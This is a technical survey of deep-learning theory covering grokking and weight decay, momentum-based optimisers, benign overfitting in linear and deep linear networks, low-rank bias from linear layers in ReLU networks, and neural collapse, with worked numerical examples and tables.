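Researchers disagree about what happens when training continues after the data are fitted. Lyu and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on addition modulo 97 and found that lowering the weight decay delayed the jump in test accuracy. Without weight decay, the network still generalised perfectly in the end, but its test accuracy no longer rose sharply.

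Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, argue that late feature learning causes grokking and that weight decay is only one way to bring it about. They trained a two-layer network on a quadratic function by gradient descent, with no penalty on the weights. The training loss fell first and the test loss much later, while the norm of the weights rose. The initial features suited linear functions better than quadratic ones, so the network first fitted the data badly with a largely linear function and learned the quadratic later. Changing a constant that multiplies the network's output lengthened or removed the delay. The same constant controlled the delay in a small transformer trained on modular addition.

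Kunin and colleagues shortened the time to grokking in modular arithmetic by unbalancing the scales of the layers' starting weights so that the early layers learned faster.

Boursier and colleagues accept that classifiers can grok without weight decay, since their loss never reaches zero and the weights keep moving. They write that, to the best of their knowledge, this cannot happen in regression. Kumar and colleagues' quadratic task, an apparent counterexample, is compatible with this claim if "fitted" means different things in the two papers. Once the squared error is exactly zero, its gradient is zero, so without weight decay the weights stop moving. If the error is merely small, the remaining gradient can still change the features slowly. In Kumar and colleagues' runs, the early fit was imperfect.

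Gning and Dohmatob make the distinction precise in a model simple enough to solve. One input equals the label multiplied by a small number ε, and the other d inputs are pure noise. The model is linear in its inputs, with the weight on the useful input written as a product uv. It is trained on n examples with squared error. If d is slightly below n, the noise inputs alone give almost every training example the right sign, but they can't remove the error completely. The remaining error then makes uv grow along a logistic curve, at a rate proportional to ε(1 − d/n).

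Test accuracy improves late in training, even without weight decay. For n = 400, d = 360 and ε = 0.01, it reaches 95 per cent when the useful input supplies about 83 per cent of the correct output. If that share starts at 1 per cent, reaching 83 per cent takes about 3,100 time units, as the paper defines them.

In this model weight decay can even prevent grokking. With the same numbers, a λ above about 0.00017 keeps the useful weight too small for the network ever to reach 95 per cent test accuracy. If there are more noise inputs than examples and ε is small, the network can use the noise inputs to fit the labels exactly, so no error remains to make the useful weight grow and test accuracy stays near chance.

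A penalty can itself cause the leftover error. In the three-weight example, it makes the sum of the weights settle at 2.99 instead of 3. This error is of order λ, but it acts on the weights for a time of order 1/λ, so its total effect need not be small. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) builds on this kind of error for networks trained with squared loss. The error is largest in the parts of the target that the initial features fit most slowly, and it keeps changing the features after the data are fitted.

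These results make it hard to argue that grokking always requires weight decay. Weight decay is necessary if the loss can reach exactly zero and plain gradient descent brings it there. Otherwise, it mostly determines how long the delay lasts, how sharp the change is and which solution training ends at.

### Shortening the wait

If the penalty drives the improvement, a larger λ should make it happen sooner, up to a point. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) tested this on addition modulo 97, with ten runs for each setting. Raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1 cut the time to generalisation sixfold, less than the tenfold cut a pure 1/λ law would give. At 0.01 and below, no run generalised. At 2, only three of the ten runs did, and at 5 none did. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* finds a similar pattern across an 84-by-90 grid of settings. The delay is inversely proportional to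 the learning rate times the weight decay, and with too much decay the network can't fit the data at all.

Momentum, which adds to each step a fraction β of the previous one, can also shorten the delay. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, solves the late phase exactly for linear models trained with momentum and finds that, when weight decay is weak, the delay scales as (1 − β)/(ηλ).

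Muscarnera and colleagues derive the best value of β. Along the set of interpolants, a weight behaves like a damped spring that the penalty pulls towards zero. It oscillates if the damping is too weak and decays slowly if the damping is too strong. It decays fastest without oscillating at β = 1 − 2√(2λη), taking on the order of 1/√(2λη) steps instead of 1/(2λη). With the penalty and step size of the completion experiment, that would be about 300 steps instead of 100,000. The calculation treats the loss as quadratic around the fitted solution, which is exact for linear regression but only an approximation for deeper networks, whose interpolants form a curved set.

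GROKtimizer first fits the data without weight decay, then adds weight decay together with this momentum. On modular addition, it reached 95 per cent test accuracy within a fixed training budget, against 70 per cent for Adam. On a leukaemia dataset with many more features than patients, logistic regression trained with GROKtimizer reached 80 per cent, against 57 per cent with the best of the other optimisers. It was no better than Adam on one of the synthetic linear tasks.

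The gains shrank with more data. When Muscarnera and colleagues trained two small language models, the second phase lowered the validation loss only slightly, and Adam sometimes reached a smaller norm but a worse validation loss. Moving faster towards a small norm helps only when models with smaller norms also predict better.

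## When does a linear network that fits noisy data still predict well?

In ordinary regression, a small weight decay can bring a fitted network close to the minimum-norm interpolant. Training targets usually contain noise, and an interpolant fits the noise along with the signal. In linear regression, fitting the noise can ruin the predictions or do almost no harm, depending on how much the inputs vary in each direction. Extra layers have little effect on the error if the network fits every training output exactly, but they can lower it a lot if training stops short of an exact fit and several outputs depend on the same few input directions.

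### The price of fitting noise

Suppose that each target is y = x·w* plus independent noise of variance σ², and that there are more inputs d than examples n. Let P be the projection onto the span of the training inputs and ε the vector of the n noise values. The minimum-norm interpolant is ŵ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, so it misses the true weights by

w* − ŵ = (I − P)w* − Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε.

The excess risk is the average of (x·(w* − ŵ))² over new inputs x. Part of it, the bias, comes from (I − P)w*, the component of the true weights that the training inputs don't determine. The rest, the variance, comes from fitting the noise.

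If the inputs are independent with variance 1, and n and d are both large, the excess risk has a simple formula, which *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* proves. For d > n it is

‖w*‖²(1 − n/d) + σ² n/(d − n),

and for d < n it is σ² d/(n − d), with no bias. With ‖w*‖² = 4 and σ² = 1:

| d/n | Bias | Variance | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
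| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 0.36 | 10 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 0.25 | 3.45 |
| 20 | 3.8 | 0.05 | 3.85 |

When d is close to n, the training inputs hardly vary along some directions, and the weights must become very large to fit noise along them. As d grows well beyond n, the weights can stay small because the fit is spread across many of them. Fitting noise of size e in a single target requires weights with a squared length of at least e²/‖x‖², or about e²/d.

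This fall in the error past the point where a model can just fit its data is the second half of double descent. In the full pattern, the test error falls as the model grows, rises to a peak near d = n, and falls again. The table doesn't show the first fall because its model always contains every relevant input. The first fall appears when small models leave some of those inputs out. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) shows the same pattern in an image classifier, ResNet-18, and in a linear model. Nonlinear deep networks still lack a complete theory, according to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026).

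Overfitting can still harm predictions when there is a second descent. In this example, always predicting zero has an excess risk of 4, and the interpolant never gets below 3 for d > n. The best ridge penalty gives about 2.6 at d = 2n and 1.6 at d = n, where the interpolant's risk is infinite. When inputs vary equally in all directions, adding more dimensions dilutes both the noise and the signal.

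### Where the noise can go

The result is different if the signal lies in a few directions and the inputs barely vary in many others. Suppose there are 1,000 examples with noise of variance 1. The inputs have 10 strong directions of variance 1 and 100,000 weak ones of variance 0.0001, and the target depends only on the strong ones, with ‖w*‖ = 1.

The weak part of each example has a squared length of about 10, and the weak parts of different examples are nearly perpendicular. A model can therefore correct an error e on one example by adding e/10 times that example's weak part to the weights, which hardly changes its other outputs. A new input overlaps with this correction only by chance, which adds about e²/100,000 to the expected squared error. Fitting the noise in all 1,000 examples this way adds about 0.01 to that error.

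Each correction has a squared length of e²/10. The strong weights therefore minimise the sum of the squared errors divided by 10, plus their own squared length. This is ridge regression with λ = 10/1,000 = 0.01, although no penalty was added to the loss. It shrinks the strong weights by about 1 per cent, which adds 0.0001 to the excess risk. Some noise also enters the strong weights, as in any regression with 10 weights and 1,000 examples, and adds another 0.01. The model's excess risk is only about 0.02, even though it fits every noisy target exactly.

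Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this happens in general. Let μ_1 ≥ μ_2 ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions. Two effective ranks measure how many directions remain after the first k:

r_k = (Σ_{i>k} μ_i) / μ_{k+1}, R_k = (Σ_{i>k} μ_i)² / Σ_{i>k} μ_i².

Both equal the number of remaining directions if these all have the same variance, and both are smaller if the variances are uneven. R_k always lies between r_k and r_k². The theorem counts a direction as weak if it comes after the first k, where k is the smallest number with r_k ≥ bn for a certain constant b. Up to constants and a factor for the probability of failure,

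variance ≤ σ² (k/n + n/R_k).

Bartlett and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so no sharper analysis could remove either term. They also show that the excess risk is at least a constant fraction of σ² if k is not small compared with n. For the bias, *Deep learning* (2021), a survey of its statistical theory, gives a sharper bound due to Tsigler and Bartlett. With s_k = Σ_{i>k} μ_i, it is

bias ≤ (s_k/n)² Σ_{i≤k} w*_i²/μ_i + Σ_{i>k} μ_i w*_i².

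In the example, k is 10, both effective ranks are 100,000 and s_k is 10, which gives the same increases in prediction error as the direct calculation. The bounds also show how the example can fail. If the weak directions had variance 0.01 instead, the built-in ridge penalty would be 1, which would halve the strong weights and add 0.25 to the error. With only 2,000 weak directions, storing the noise would add about as much error as the noise itself, however small their variance.

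Benign overfitting therefore needs many more weak directions than examples, and the variances of those directions must add up to much less than n. If the inputs have infinitely many directions and a fixed covariance, few patterns of variance meet both conditions. Bartlett and colleagues show that variances of the form i^(−a) (ln(i + 1))^(−c) meet them only if a = 1 and c > 1, which makes their sum barely finite. The conditions are much easier to meet in finite dimensions. The variances may even fall exponentially if every direction also has a little extra variance, the number of directions grows faster than n, and the total extra variance is small compared with n but not exponentially small.

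### More layers, the same stored noise

With several layers, gradient flow can end at many different interpolants, so depth might seem to offer a better place for the noise. For squared error it doesn't. Chatterji and Long (2023), in *Deep Linear Networks can Benignly Overfit when Shallow Ones Do*, split the end-to-end matrix A of a fitted network into

A = AP + A_⊥, with A_⊥ = A(I − P).

As before, AP is the minimum-norm interpolant, whatever the depth, the width or the starting weights. If A* is the best linear map, and E is the matrix whose n rows are the noise in the training outputs, then

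A* − A = (A* − A_⊥)(I − P) − Eᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹X.

The last term is the stored noise, and it contains nothing about the layers. For a network with q outputs, the theorem bounds the excess risk by three terms:

- the bias of the minimum-norm interpolant, at most (s_k/n)‖A*‖²;
- its variance, at most q log(q/δ)(k/n + n/R_k);
- an extra term, (s_k/n)‖A_⊥‖².

These hold up to constants, with probability at least 1 minus a multiple of δ, provided n is large compared with k, r_0 and log(1/δ). The noise affects the upper layers during training, so A_⊥ can depend on it too. The extra term in the theorem accounts for this dependence.

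The size of A_⊥ depends mostly on the first layer. Every gradient step adds multiples of the training inputs to the rows of W_1, so the part of W_1 outside their span, W_1(I − P), never moves. The network passes it on through the upper layers:

A_⊥ = W_L…W_2 W_1(I − P).

If W_1 starts at zero, A_⊥ stays zero, and a network of any depth that fits the data ends exactly at the minimum-norm interpolant. Chatterji and Long also study networks whose first-layer entries start random with standard deviation α, whose last-layer entries start random with standard deviation β, and whose middle layers start as identity matrices. If β and the width are large enough, their bound on the extra term shrinks at least as fast as α². Greater width also reduces part of the bound. Greater depth increases the bound, in part because the theorem requires β to grow like √L. This is only an upper bound, so it does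 not prove that deeper networks predict worse.

A nonzero start can reduce the error if it happens to be a good guess. Chatterji, Long and Bartlett (2021), in *The Interplay Between Implicit Bias and Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, consider one output and balanced layers whose initial end-to-end weights are w_0. By a formula of Azulay and colleagues, a network that fits the data ends at the interpolant with the smallest

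‖w‖^(3/2) − w·w_0/√‖w_0‖.

The second term pulls the solution towards the direction of w_0, but only outside the span of the inputs. The bias then depends on the distance between w* and a rescaled w_0, whereas the bias of the minimum-norm interpolant depends on ‖w*‖. Random starts don't help on average. If w_0 and −w_0 are equally likely, the squared length of the errors they cause outside the span adds to the risk.

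Chatterji and Long tested their theory on three-layer networks with three outputs, trained on n = 100 examples. Ten input directions had variance 1 and the others 0.01. The noise had variance 1, and the true matrix was random with ‖A*‖ = 1. They trained by gradient descent until the loss was below 10⁻⁷ and averaged the results over 20 runs. The excess risk rose with the starting scales of the first and last layers. When either scale was close to zero, the network ended near the minimum-norm interpolant.

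The theorem covers small α but not small β. Small β may work because a very wide random first layer changes lengths and angles only moderately, so the last layer trains almost like a linear regression started from zero. Overfitting was far from benign in this experiment. With 1,000 inputs, for example, the formulas above give the minimum-norm interpolant an excess risk of about 0.6, compared with about 0.02 for always predicting zero. The experiment therefore tests how closely deep networks match the minimum-norm interpolant, but it does not show that matching it leads to good predictions.

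A repeat of the experiment with three-layer ReLU networks used 500 examples with 10 inputs of variance 1, and targets from a random two-layer ReLU network plus noise. The excess risk again rose with the scale of the first layer, but the scale of the last layer made little difference. The linear theory can't explain either result. The 500 training inputs span all 10 input directions, so a linear network would have no component outside the span and could not fit the noisy targets.

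### What weight decay removes

Under gradient flow with weight decay, the loss still doesn't change W_1(I − P), but the penalty shrinks it as e^(−2λt). The other layers stay bounded, so A_⊥ goes to zero for any λ > 0 and at any depth. W_1(I − P) shrinks tenfold in a time of about 1.15/λ. Weight decay therefore removes the effect of a large random initialisation on unseen input directions. But a very small λ doesn't remove the noise the network has fitted, so the network predicts no better than the minimum-norm interpolant.

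This matters most when new inputs vary in many directions that the training inputs do not. *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Laus, Parkinson and colleagues, 2025) studies one such case, reconstructing a signal from a few measurements, as in medical imaging. A signal x has D entries, and a known measurement matrix B gives m < D measurements y = Bx. The network must recover x from y. All signals lie in a subspace of unknown dimension s, much smaller than D, so the training inputs span only s of the m input directions. The training data contain no noise, but later measurements contain noise in all m directions.

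Laus and colleagues prove that gradient descent with weight decay finds a network that fits the data and ignores the unexplored directions. They make these assumptions:

- B roughly preserves the lengths of all signals in the subspace.
- Each layer starts with Gaussian weights whose variance is one over the number of its inputs, a common scheme in practice.
- The hidden layers are wider than D times a factor that depends on the depth and on how evenly the training signals fill the subspace.
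- λ is proportional to a chosen accuracy γ, and the step size is below a stated limit.

Training then has two phases. In the first, the relative training error falls by at least a constant factor per step until it is of order γ. In the second, the error stays at that order while weight decay shrinks the part of A that acts on unexplored directions to a negative power of the width. The second phase takes on the order of 1/γ steps, or 1/(ηλ) in terms of the step size η.

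If the measurement noise has standard deviation σ, the reconstruction error is then at most of order σ√s, plus terms that vanish as γ shrinks and the width grows. Without weight decay, the error is at least of order σ(√(D(m − s)/m) − √s) if the network fits the training data well. With D = 200, m = 100 and s = 5, these bounds are about 2.2σ and 11.5σ, ignoring constant factors. In simulations of this size with five-layer networks, weight decay made the reconstructions considerably more robust to noise.

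A single matrix trained from zero would not have this problem, because its rows never leave the span of the training inputs. The theorem adds that a deep network can start from ordinary random weights without getting trapped at one of the low-rank minima that weight decay creates. It covers training only up to a set number of steps, and both that number and the required width grow if some directions of the subspace are much weaker than others in the training signals, as is often the case in real data.

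In the experiments, both errors fell at the same rate for subspace dimensions s between 2 and 32. The theorem does not cover the effect of depth, but on signals with 64 entries and 32 measurements, deeper networks removed more of the unwanted component while reaching similar training errors. A likely reason is that weight decay shrinks all L layers along the directions of this component, so their product shrinks faster in a deeper network. Here Laus and colleagues used λ = 0.0001 with half the summed squared error of 1,000 examples, which is equivalent to λ = 10⁻⁷ in the convention C(A) + λ‖θ‖². In three-layer networks, a larger λ removed the component sooner but left a larger training error, roughly ten times λ in their units.

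### When learning few directions lowers the error

The bias of deep networks toward low-rank solutions can't improve the interpolant when every training example includes all the outputs and the inputs cover every direction, because only one linear map then fits the data exactly. The bias can help if training stops before the network reaches that map. Lampinen and Ganguli (2018), in *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning*, analysed this case for a low-rank true map A* and orthonormal training inputs, with as many inputs as input dimensions. The network is then trained to match Φ = A* + Z, where Z is a noise matrix.

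With 100 inputs, 50 outputs and noise of variance 0.01 in each entry, the singular values of Z alone lie between about 0.29 and 1.71. If A* has one direction of strength 3, it appears in Φ as a singular value of 3.25, well above the noise. The noise also turns the direction a little. The cosine of the angle between the true and observed directions on the input side, multiplied by the same cosine on the output side, is 0.92. A true direction weaker than 0.84 would not stand out from the noise, and we could learn nothing about it from the strongest direction of Φ.

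A two-layer network with small initial weights learns the direction of strength 3.25 first and the noise later. Its test error is lowest when the learned strength of that direction reaches 3 × 0.92 = 2.75, before the noise directions have grown. The table compares this with other ways of training on the same data, with errors given relative to the error of always predicting zero.

| Method | Test error |
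|---|---|
| Exact fit, any depth | 5.6 |
| One matrix, best stopping time or best ridge penalty | 0.85 |
| Two layers, best weight decay | 0.26 |
| Two layers, tiny start, best stopping time | 0.16 |
| Three layers, weight decay just strong enough to remove the noise | 0.16 |

The single matrix does badly because it can't suppress the noise without shrinking the signal by the same factor. With two layers, weight decay also removes the noise, but it weakens the signal more than with three layers. The three-layer result assumes that training finds the best minimum.

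In Lampinen and Ganguli's theory, the best test error depends on the true map and the noise, and hardly on network size, as long as the network is large enough to learn the task. In their simulations, networks with random starts reached nearly the same minimum test error as the formula predicts for aligned starts, but took slightly longer to reach it with two weight matrices and much longer with four.

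If A* has several directions, no single stopping time is best for all of them. By the time the network learns a weak direction, it has already overfitted the strong ones, whose singular values in Φ are inflated by noise. Lampinen and Ganguli therefore propose a method that doesn't use gradient descent. It shrinks each singular value of Φ that stands out from the noise by the amount that is best for that value, and sets the rest to zero. This is provably at least as good as stopping gradient descent at the best time.

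Their theory also explains why networks learn random targets more slowly than structured ones. If we replace the outputs in the example with random numbers of the same variance, the largest singular value falls from 3.25 to about 1.85. As a result, a two-layer network that starts at strength 0.001 needs about 1.6 times as long to learn half of its strongest direction.

Low-rank learning is useful in this way only with several outputs, because with one output A is a single row and always has rank one. Outputs help each other if they depend on the same input directions. Lampinen and Ganguli analysed two tasks that share their inputs and found that the benefit of joint training depends on the strengths of the tasks and the angle between their input directions, but not on their output directions. For example, take two tasks with 50 outputs each and exactly the same input direction. The weaker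 task, of strength 0.84, has a relative error of 1 when trained alone, because the noise hides it. Training it jointly with the other task, of strength 3, lowers its error to about 0.5 at the best stopping time. A task that is already strong gains little, and joint training raises its error unless the other task's input direction is very close to its own.

If the true map is not low-rank, learning the strongest directions first can increase the error. For example, if the entries of A* are independent Gaussians, no method has a lower average error than shrinking all of Φ by one factor, as ridge regression does. The largest singular values of Φ are then large partly because noise inflated them, so a network that learns them first learns too much noise.

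Lampinen and Ganguli repeated their experiments with leaky ReLU units, which scale negative values down. The error again fell in stages and later rose, but overfitting began earlier than in linear networks, especially in deeper ones. They suggest that in a nonlinear network, directions that contain only noise can grow along with a strong direction once the network has learned it. In a linear network with whitened inputs and an aligned start, each direction grows independently of the others.

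## What do linear layers do inside a nonlinear network?

Practical networks are nonlinear, but many multiply two or more weight matrices with no activation between them. The proofs about weight decay hold for such a product, because an L2 penalty on its factors is still a penalty on the singular values of the product. How this changes the network's predictions depends on what comes before and after the linear layers.

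### Linear layers before one ReLU layer

A ReLU unit returns its input t if t is positive and zero otherwise, written [t]₊. A ReLU network with two weight matrices and one output computes

f(x) = Σ_k a_k [w_k·x + b_k]₊ + c.

Let W be the matrix with the vectors w_k as its rows. Ongie and Willett (2022), in *The Role of Linear Layers in Nonlinear Interpolating Networks*, replaced W by a product W_{L−1}…W_1 of wide matrices. The network can still compute exactly the same functions, so depth can only change which of them training prefers. If the penalty leaves out the constants b_k and c, the smallest sum of squared weights that computes f is

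R_L(f) = min [ ‖a‖² + (L − 1) Σ_i σ_i(W)^(2/(L−1)) ],

where the minimum runs over all two-layer networks that compute f. (Ongie and Willett divide this cost by L.) Weight decay on all the layers is thus a Schatten penalty on one virtual matrix W, plus the usual penalty on a. With one added linear layer it is the nuclear norm, and with more it favours low rank more strongly.

If W has low rank, all the ReLU units respond to the same few directions of the input, and f is constant along every direction at right angles to them. Such a function is a multi-index model,

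f(x) = g(v_1·x, …, v_r·x),

with r smaller than the number of inputs and g any function of r numbers. With r = 1 it is a single-index model.

An example that Parkinson and colleagues analyse shows the effect. The training points are the origin, with target 0, and (0.94, 0.34) and (−0.94, 0.34), both with target 1. Two of the interpolants are

- g(x) = [0.94x_1 + 0.34x_2]₊ + [−0.94x_1 + 0.34x_2]₊, with one ReLU unit pointing at each of the two outer points;
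- h(x) = 1.06|x_1|, which ignores x_2.

With two weight matrices, the minimum sum of squared weights is 4 for g and 4.26 for h, and Parkinson and colleagues prove that every other interpolant has a larger minimum than g. Adding one linear layer raises the minimum to 5.62 for g but only 4.96 for h, because the two rows of W in h are parallel.

To measure how many directions a function depends on, they use the expected gradient outer product,

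C_f = E[∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ],

where E is the average over inputs. For a direction v of length 1, v·C_f v is the average squared slope of f along v. The rank of C_f, which they call the index rank, is therefore the number of independent directions in which f varies. They treat the square roots of its eigenvalues as the singular values of f. These are 1.06 and 0 for h. For g they are 0.83 and 0.38 if the inputs are spread evenly around the origin, so g has index rank 2.

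In general, let r be the index rank of f and M half its cost with two weight matrices, which is large when f bends a lot. Parkinson and colleagues prove that

L·M^(2/L) ≤ R_L(f) ≤ L·r^(1−2/L)·M^(2/L).

As L grows, M^(2/L) tends to 1 and R_L(f)/L tends to r, so each added linear layer makes the number of directions matter more relative to the bending.

With too many linear layers, the interpolant with the smallest weight penalty can therefore use too few directions. Parkinson and colleagues sampled the function [x_1]₊ − [x_2]₊, which has index rank 2, at 32 points and found an interpolant of index rank 1 that oscillates heavily, with M of about 287.5. Its penalty divided by L is 287.5^(2/L), whereas the two ReLU units that make up the true function give 2 at every depth. The oscillating function has the smaller penalty when the network has 17 or more weight matrices.

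Linear layers don't always align the units either. Ongie and Willett placed training points on two rays. When the rays were 99 degrees apart, adding one linear layer gave the interpolant with aligned units a smaller weight norm than the unaligned one. At 94 degrees, the unaligned one still had the smaller norm. If the input is one-dimensional, there is nothing to align, and the interpolants with the smallest weight norm are the same at every depth.

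### Do fewer directions mean better predictions?

Functions of many inputs are hard to learn unless they have some structure. For functions with bounded slopes on 20 inputs, the lowest squared error any method can guarantee falls with the number of examples n like n^(−1/11), so halving it takes about 2,000 times as much data. If the function varies along only one unknown direction, the error can fall like n^(−2/3), and halving it takes 2.8 times as much. According to Parkinson and colleagues, earlier work by Bach shows that a penalised network with two weight matrices already achieves this faster rate. Adding linear layers can therefore improve only the constant factor in the error, which still matters when data are scarce.

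Their experiments show such an improvement. They drew inputs uniformly from a 20-dimensional cube, built targets from 21 ReLU units whose weight matrix had rank 1, 2 or 5, and added label noise with standard deviation 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 1. They used validation data to choose λ and the number of linear layers, and tuned λ the same way for the comparison networks without linear layers. When tested on 2,048 new examples, the networks with linear layers needed fewer training examples to approach the lowest possible error, which is the noise variance. They also predicted better on inputs from a cube twice as wide.

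The trained networks had also found the right directions. Parkinson and colleagues counted the singular values of each learned function above 0.001. With a little label noise and a well-chosen depth, the count was almost always equal to the true rank. Otherwise it was often between the true rank and 20. Using too many linear layers risks pushing the count below the true rank, but this never happened with up to nine weight matrices. The learned directions may not be the ones along which the inputs vary most, so reducing the inputs by principal component analysis beforehand can discard a direction the function depends on.

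The targets in these experiments were all built to depend on few directions, so the experiments don't show how often linear layers help on natural data. The theory describes only the functions that need the smallest weights, not the path of training. It also doesn't extend to several nonlinear layers, and adding ReLU layers instead of linear ones did not improve predictions on single-index data.

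### Linear layers at the output end

In a classifier, linear layers can also come last. Papyan, Han and Donoho reported in 2020 that image classifiers trained well past the point of fitting their data end up with a very regular last hidden layer, a pattern they called neural collapse. Call the vector that enters the last weight matrix the feature vector of an example. Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues (2024), in *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse*, measure the pattern with three numbers:

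- **NC1** is the variance of the features within classes divided by the variance between class means. It is 0 if all examples of a class share one feature vector.
- **NC2** is the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of the matrix of class means. It is 1 if the means are equally long and at right angles.
- **NC3** is the average cosine between an example's features and the row of the last weight matrix for its class. It is 1 if they are parallel.

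(In networks that subtract the overall mean, the class means form a simplex, with equal lengths and the largest equal angles possible, instead of right angles.)

When the last two layers are linear, NC1 follows if the network fits the targets and the last two layers are balanced, meaning W_LᵀW_L = W_{L−1}W_{L−1}ᵀ. Let z and z′ be the features of two examples in the same class, which are outputs of W_{L−1}. Both examples have the same target, a vector with a 1 for the correct class, so W_L z = W_L z′ and W_L maps z − z′ to zero. Balance implies that the outputs of W_{L−1} lie in the span of the rows of W_L, so z − z′ lies there too. The only vector in that span that W_L maps to zero is zero itself, so z = z′.

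For example, let W_L be the row (1, 0). The features (1, 3) and (1, −5) are far apart, but both give the output 1. If the layers are balanced, W_{L−1} can produce only multiples of (1, 0), so any example with output 1 must have the features (1, 0). Jacot and colleagues prove that NC1 stays small when the two conditions are slightly violated.

Weight decay shrinks any imbalance between neighbouring linear layers, as it does in a purely linear network. Jacot and colleagues prove that gradient descent first fits the data and then balances the linear layers, even when there are nonlinear layers below them. They assume that the first layer is at least as wide as the number of examples, that the later widths do not increase, and that the activation is smooth with a slope that never reaches zero, which excludes the ReLU. They also assume that the starting weights are small in the second layer and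 large enough in the others.

The other two measures improve with the number m of linear layers at the end. In a balanced product, the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of the last matrix is the m-th root of the same ratio for the whole product. If the ratio for the product is 16, the ratio for the last matrix is 4 with two linear layers, 2 with four and 1.4 with eight. As the last matrix's ratio approaches 1, the features become a rotated and rescaled copy of the targets, which gives NC2 and NC3. This works only if the ratio for the product doesn't grow with m. Jacot and colleagues prove that it stays bounded at global minima of the penalised objective. They also argue that large step sizes limit the ratio, because gradient descent with step size η tends to settle where the curvature is at most about 2/η, and badly conditioned linear layers would make the curvature larger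 than that.

Experiments tested the theory on fully connected networks trained on MNIST, with one to five linear layers after five nonlinear ones, and on a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR10, with one to six linear layers on top. Averaged over 50 runs at each depth, NC2 improved clearly in the last layer with more linear layers, but got slightly worse at the input of the linear part. NC1 hardly depended on the number of linear layers, as expected, because two are enough. The imbalance between linear layers fell exponentially, while the imbalance between nonlinear layers levelled off at a much higher value.

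### The kind of weight decay matters

The argument for balance assumes plain gradient steps, but most optimisers rescale each entry of the gradient. Adam does this using the entry's typical size. Coupled weight decay adds the penalty's gradient to the loss gradient before this rescaling. Decoupled weight decay, used in AdamW, shrinks the weights in a separate step.

Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, compared optimizers in about 3,900 training runs on ordinary image classifiers. A ResNet9 trained on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, reached a final NC1 of 0.05 with stochastic gradient descent, 0.04 with Adam and 0.20 with AdamW.

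Their explanation uses the sum of the rows of the last weight matrix, which must go to zero if the features collapse to a simplex. For the cross-entropy loss, the gradients of these rows add up to zero. Plain gradient steps therefore never change the sum, and weight decay shrinks it exponentially, just as it shrinks the part of a linear network's first layer that the training inputs don't reach. Adam and AdamW rescale the gradients, which then no longer add up to zero, so the sum can grow. Zhao and colleagues analyse a simplified optimiser that uses only the sign of each gradient entry, with freely adjustable features. They prove that the sum settles at a positive value if the decay is decoupled, and goes to zero if it is coupled and the step size decreases to zero. At the end of the FashionMNIST runs, the sum was 0.0002 for stochastic gradient descent, 0.34 for Adam and 5.33 for AdamW.

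Rupa (2026), in *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, found that in small networks weight decay determines how fast collapse happens, and that too little or too much prevents it. With Adam and coupled decay, collapse did not occur at coefficients of 0.0005 and above. In fully connected networks on MNIST, it occurred when the average feature length had fallen to about 1.05, almost regardless of depth, width and weight decay. When Rupa multiplied the features by 0.3 or 3 and resumed training, their length returned to the same value. These networks ended in a single linear layer, so the balance argument doesn't cover them.

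### When a lower rank is cheaper than collapse

With K classes, collapsed class means at right angles have rank K. If only linear layers follow and the loss is the squared error, the features need rank K because the outputs must match K independent target vectors. A ReLU removes this restriction because it can raise the rank of a matrix. For example, the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) has rank 1, but applying a ReLU to its entries gives the identity, which has rank 2. Layers below a ReLU can therefore reduce the penalty by having a lower rank than the outputs.

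Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024), in *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, showed that this makes deep neural collapse, meaning collapse in all of the last several layers, non-optimal. They studied the deep unconstrained features model, which treats the features entering the last L layers as free variables with their own penalty and applies a ReLU between the layers. They proved that other solutions have a lower penalised objective if L = 3 and K ≥ 10, or if L ≥ 4 and K ≥ 6.

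The construction assigns each of ten classes a different pair of points from a set of five. In the middle layers, each class's feature vector has five entries, with equal positive values at its two points and zeros elsewhere, so the features have rank 5 instead of 10. The last hidden layer has one unit for each pair, which sums the entries outside the pair and subtracts those inside. If the positive values are 1, the unit computes −2 for its own class, 0 for the six classes that share one point with it, and 2 for the three that share none. After the ReLU, its output is nonzero only for those three classes. The resulting 10 × 10 matrix of outputs has full rank, so the last layer can map it to the targets.

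Gradient descent finds such low-rank solutions in practice. Súkeník and colleagues trained a ResNet20 with a four-layer ReLU head on CIFAR-10, penalising only the head and its input features, and the intermediate class means had rank 5 or 6. With a five-layer head and ordinary weight decay on all the weights, the third layer had rank 5 to 7 on MNIST and 8 or 9 on CIFAR-10, though CIFAR-10 needed strong weight decay. Every network still mapped the examples of each class to one point, and this part of collapse remains provably optimal in the last layer of the model.

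With cross-entropy, a low-rank solution can beat neural collapse even without a ReLU, because the output for the correct class only has to be the largest. *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias* (Garrod and Keating, 2024) analyses L linear layers on top of free features. One alternative to collapse groups the classes in pairs. An example gets the output α for its own class, −α for the partner class and 0 for all others. The correct output then exceeds every other output by at least α, compared with exactly α in a collapsed network at the same scale, so the paired solution fits at least as well.

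To compare the penalties, consider the matrix of outputs for one example per class. It has K − 1 singular values equal to α under collapse and K/2 equal to 2α under pairing. The free features count as one more factor, so the penalty is proportional to the sum of the singular values raised to the power p = 2/(L + 1). Leaving out α^p, the two sums are K − 1 and (K/2)·2^p:

| Classes K | Layers L | Collapse | Pairing |
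|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 3.17 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 2.83 |
| 6 | 2 | 5 | 4.76 |
| 10 | 2 | 9 | 7.94 |

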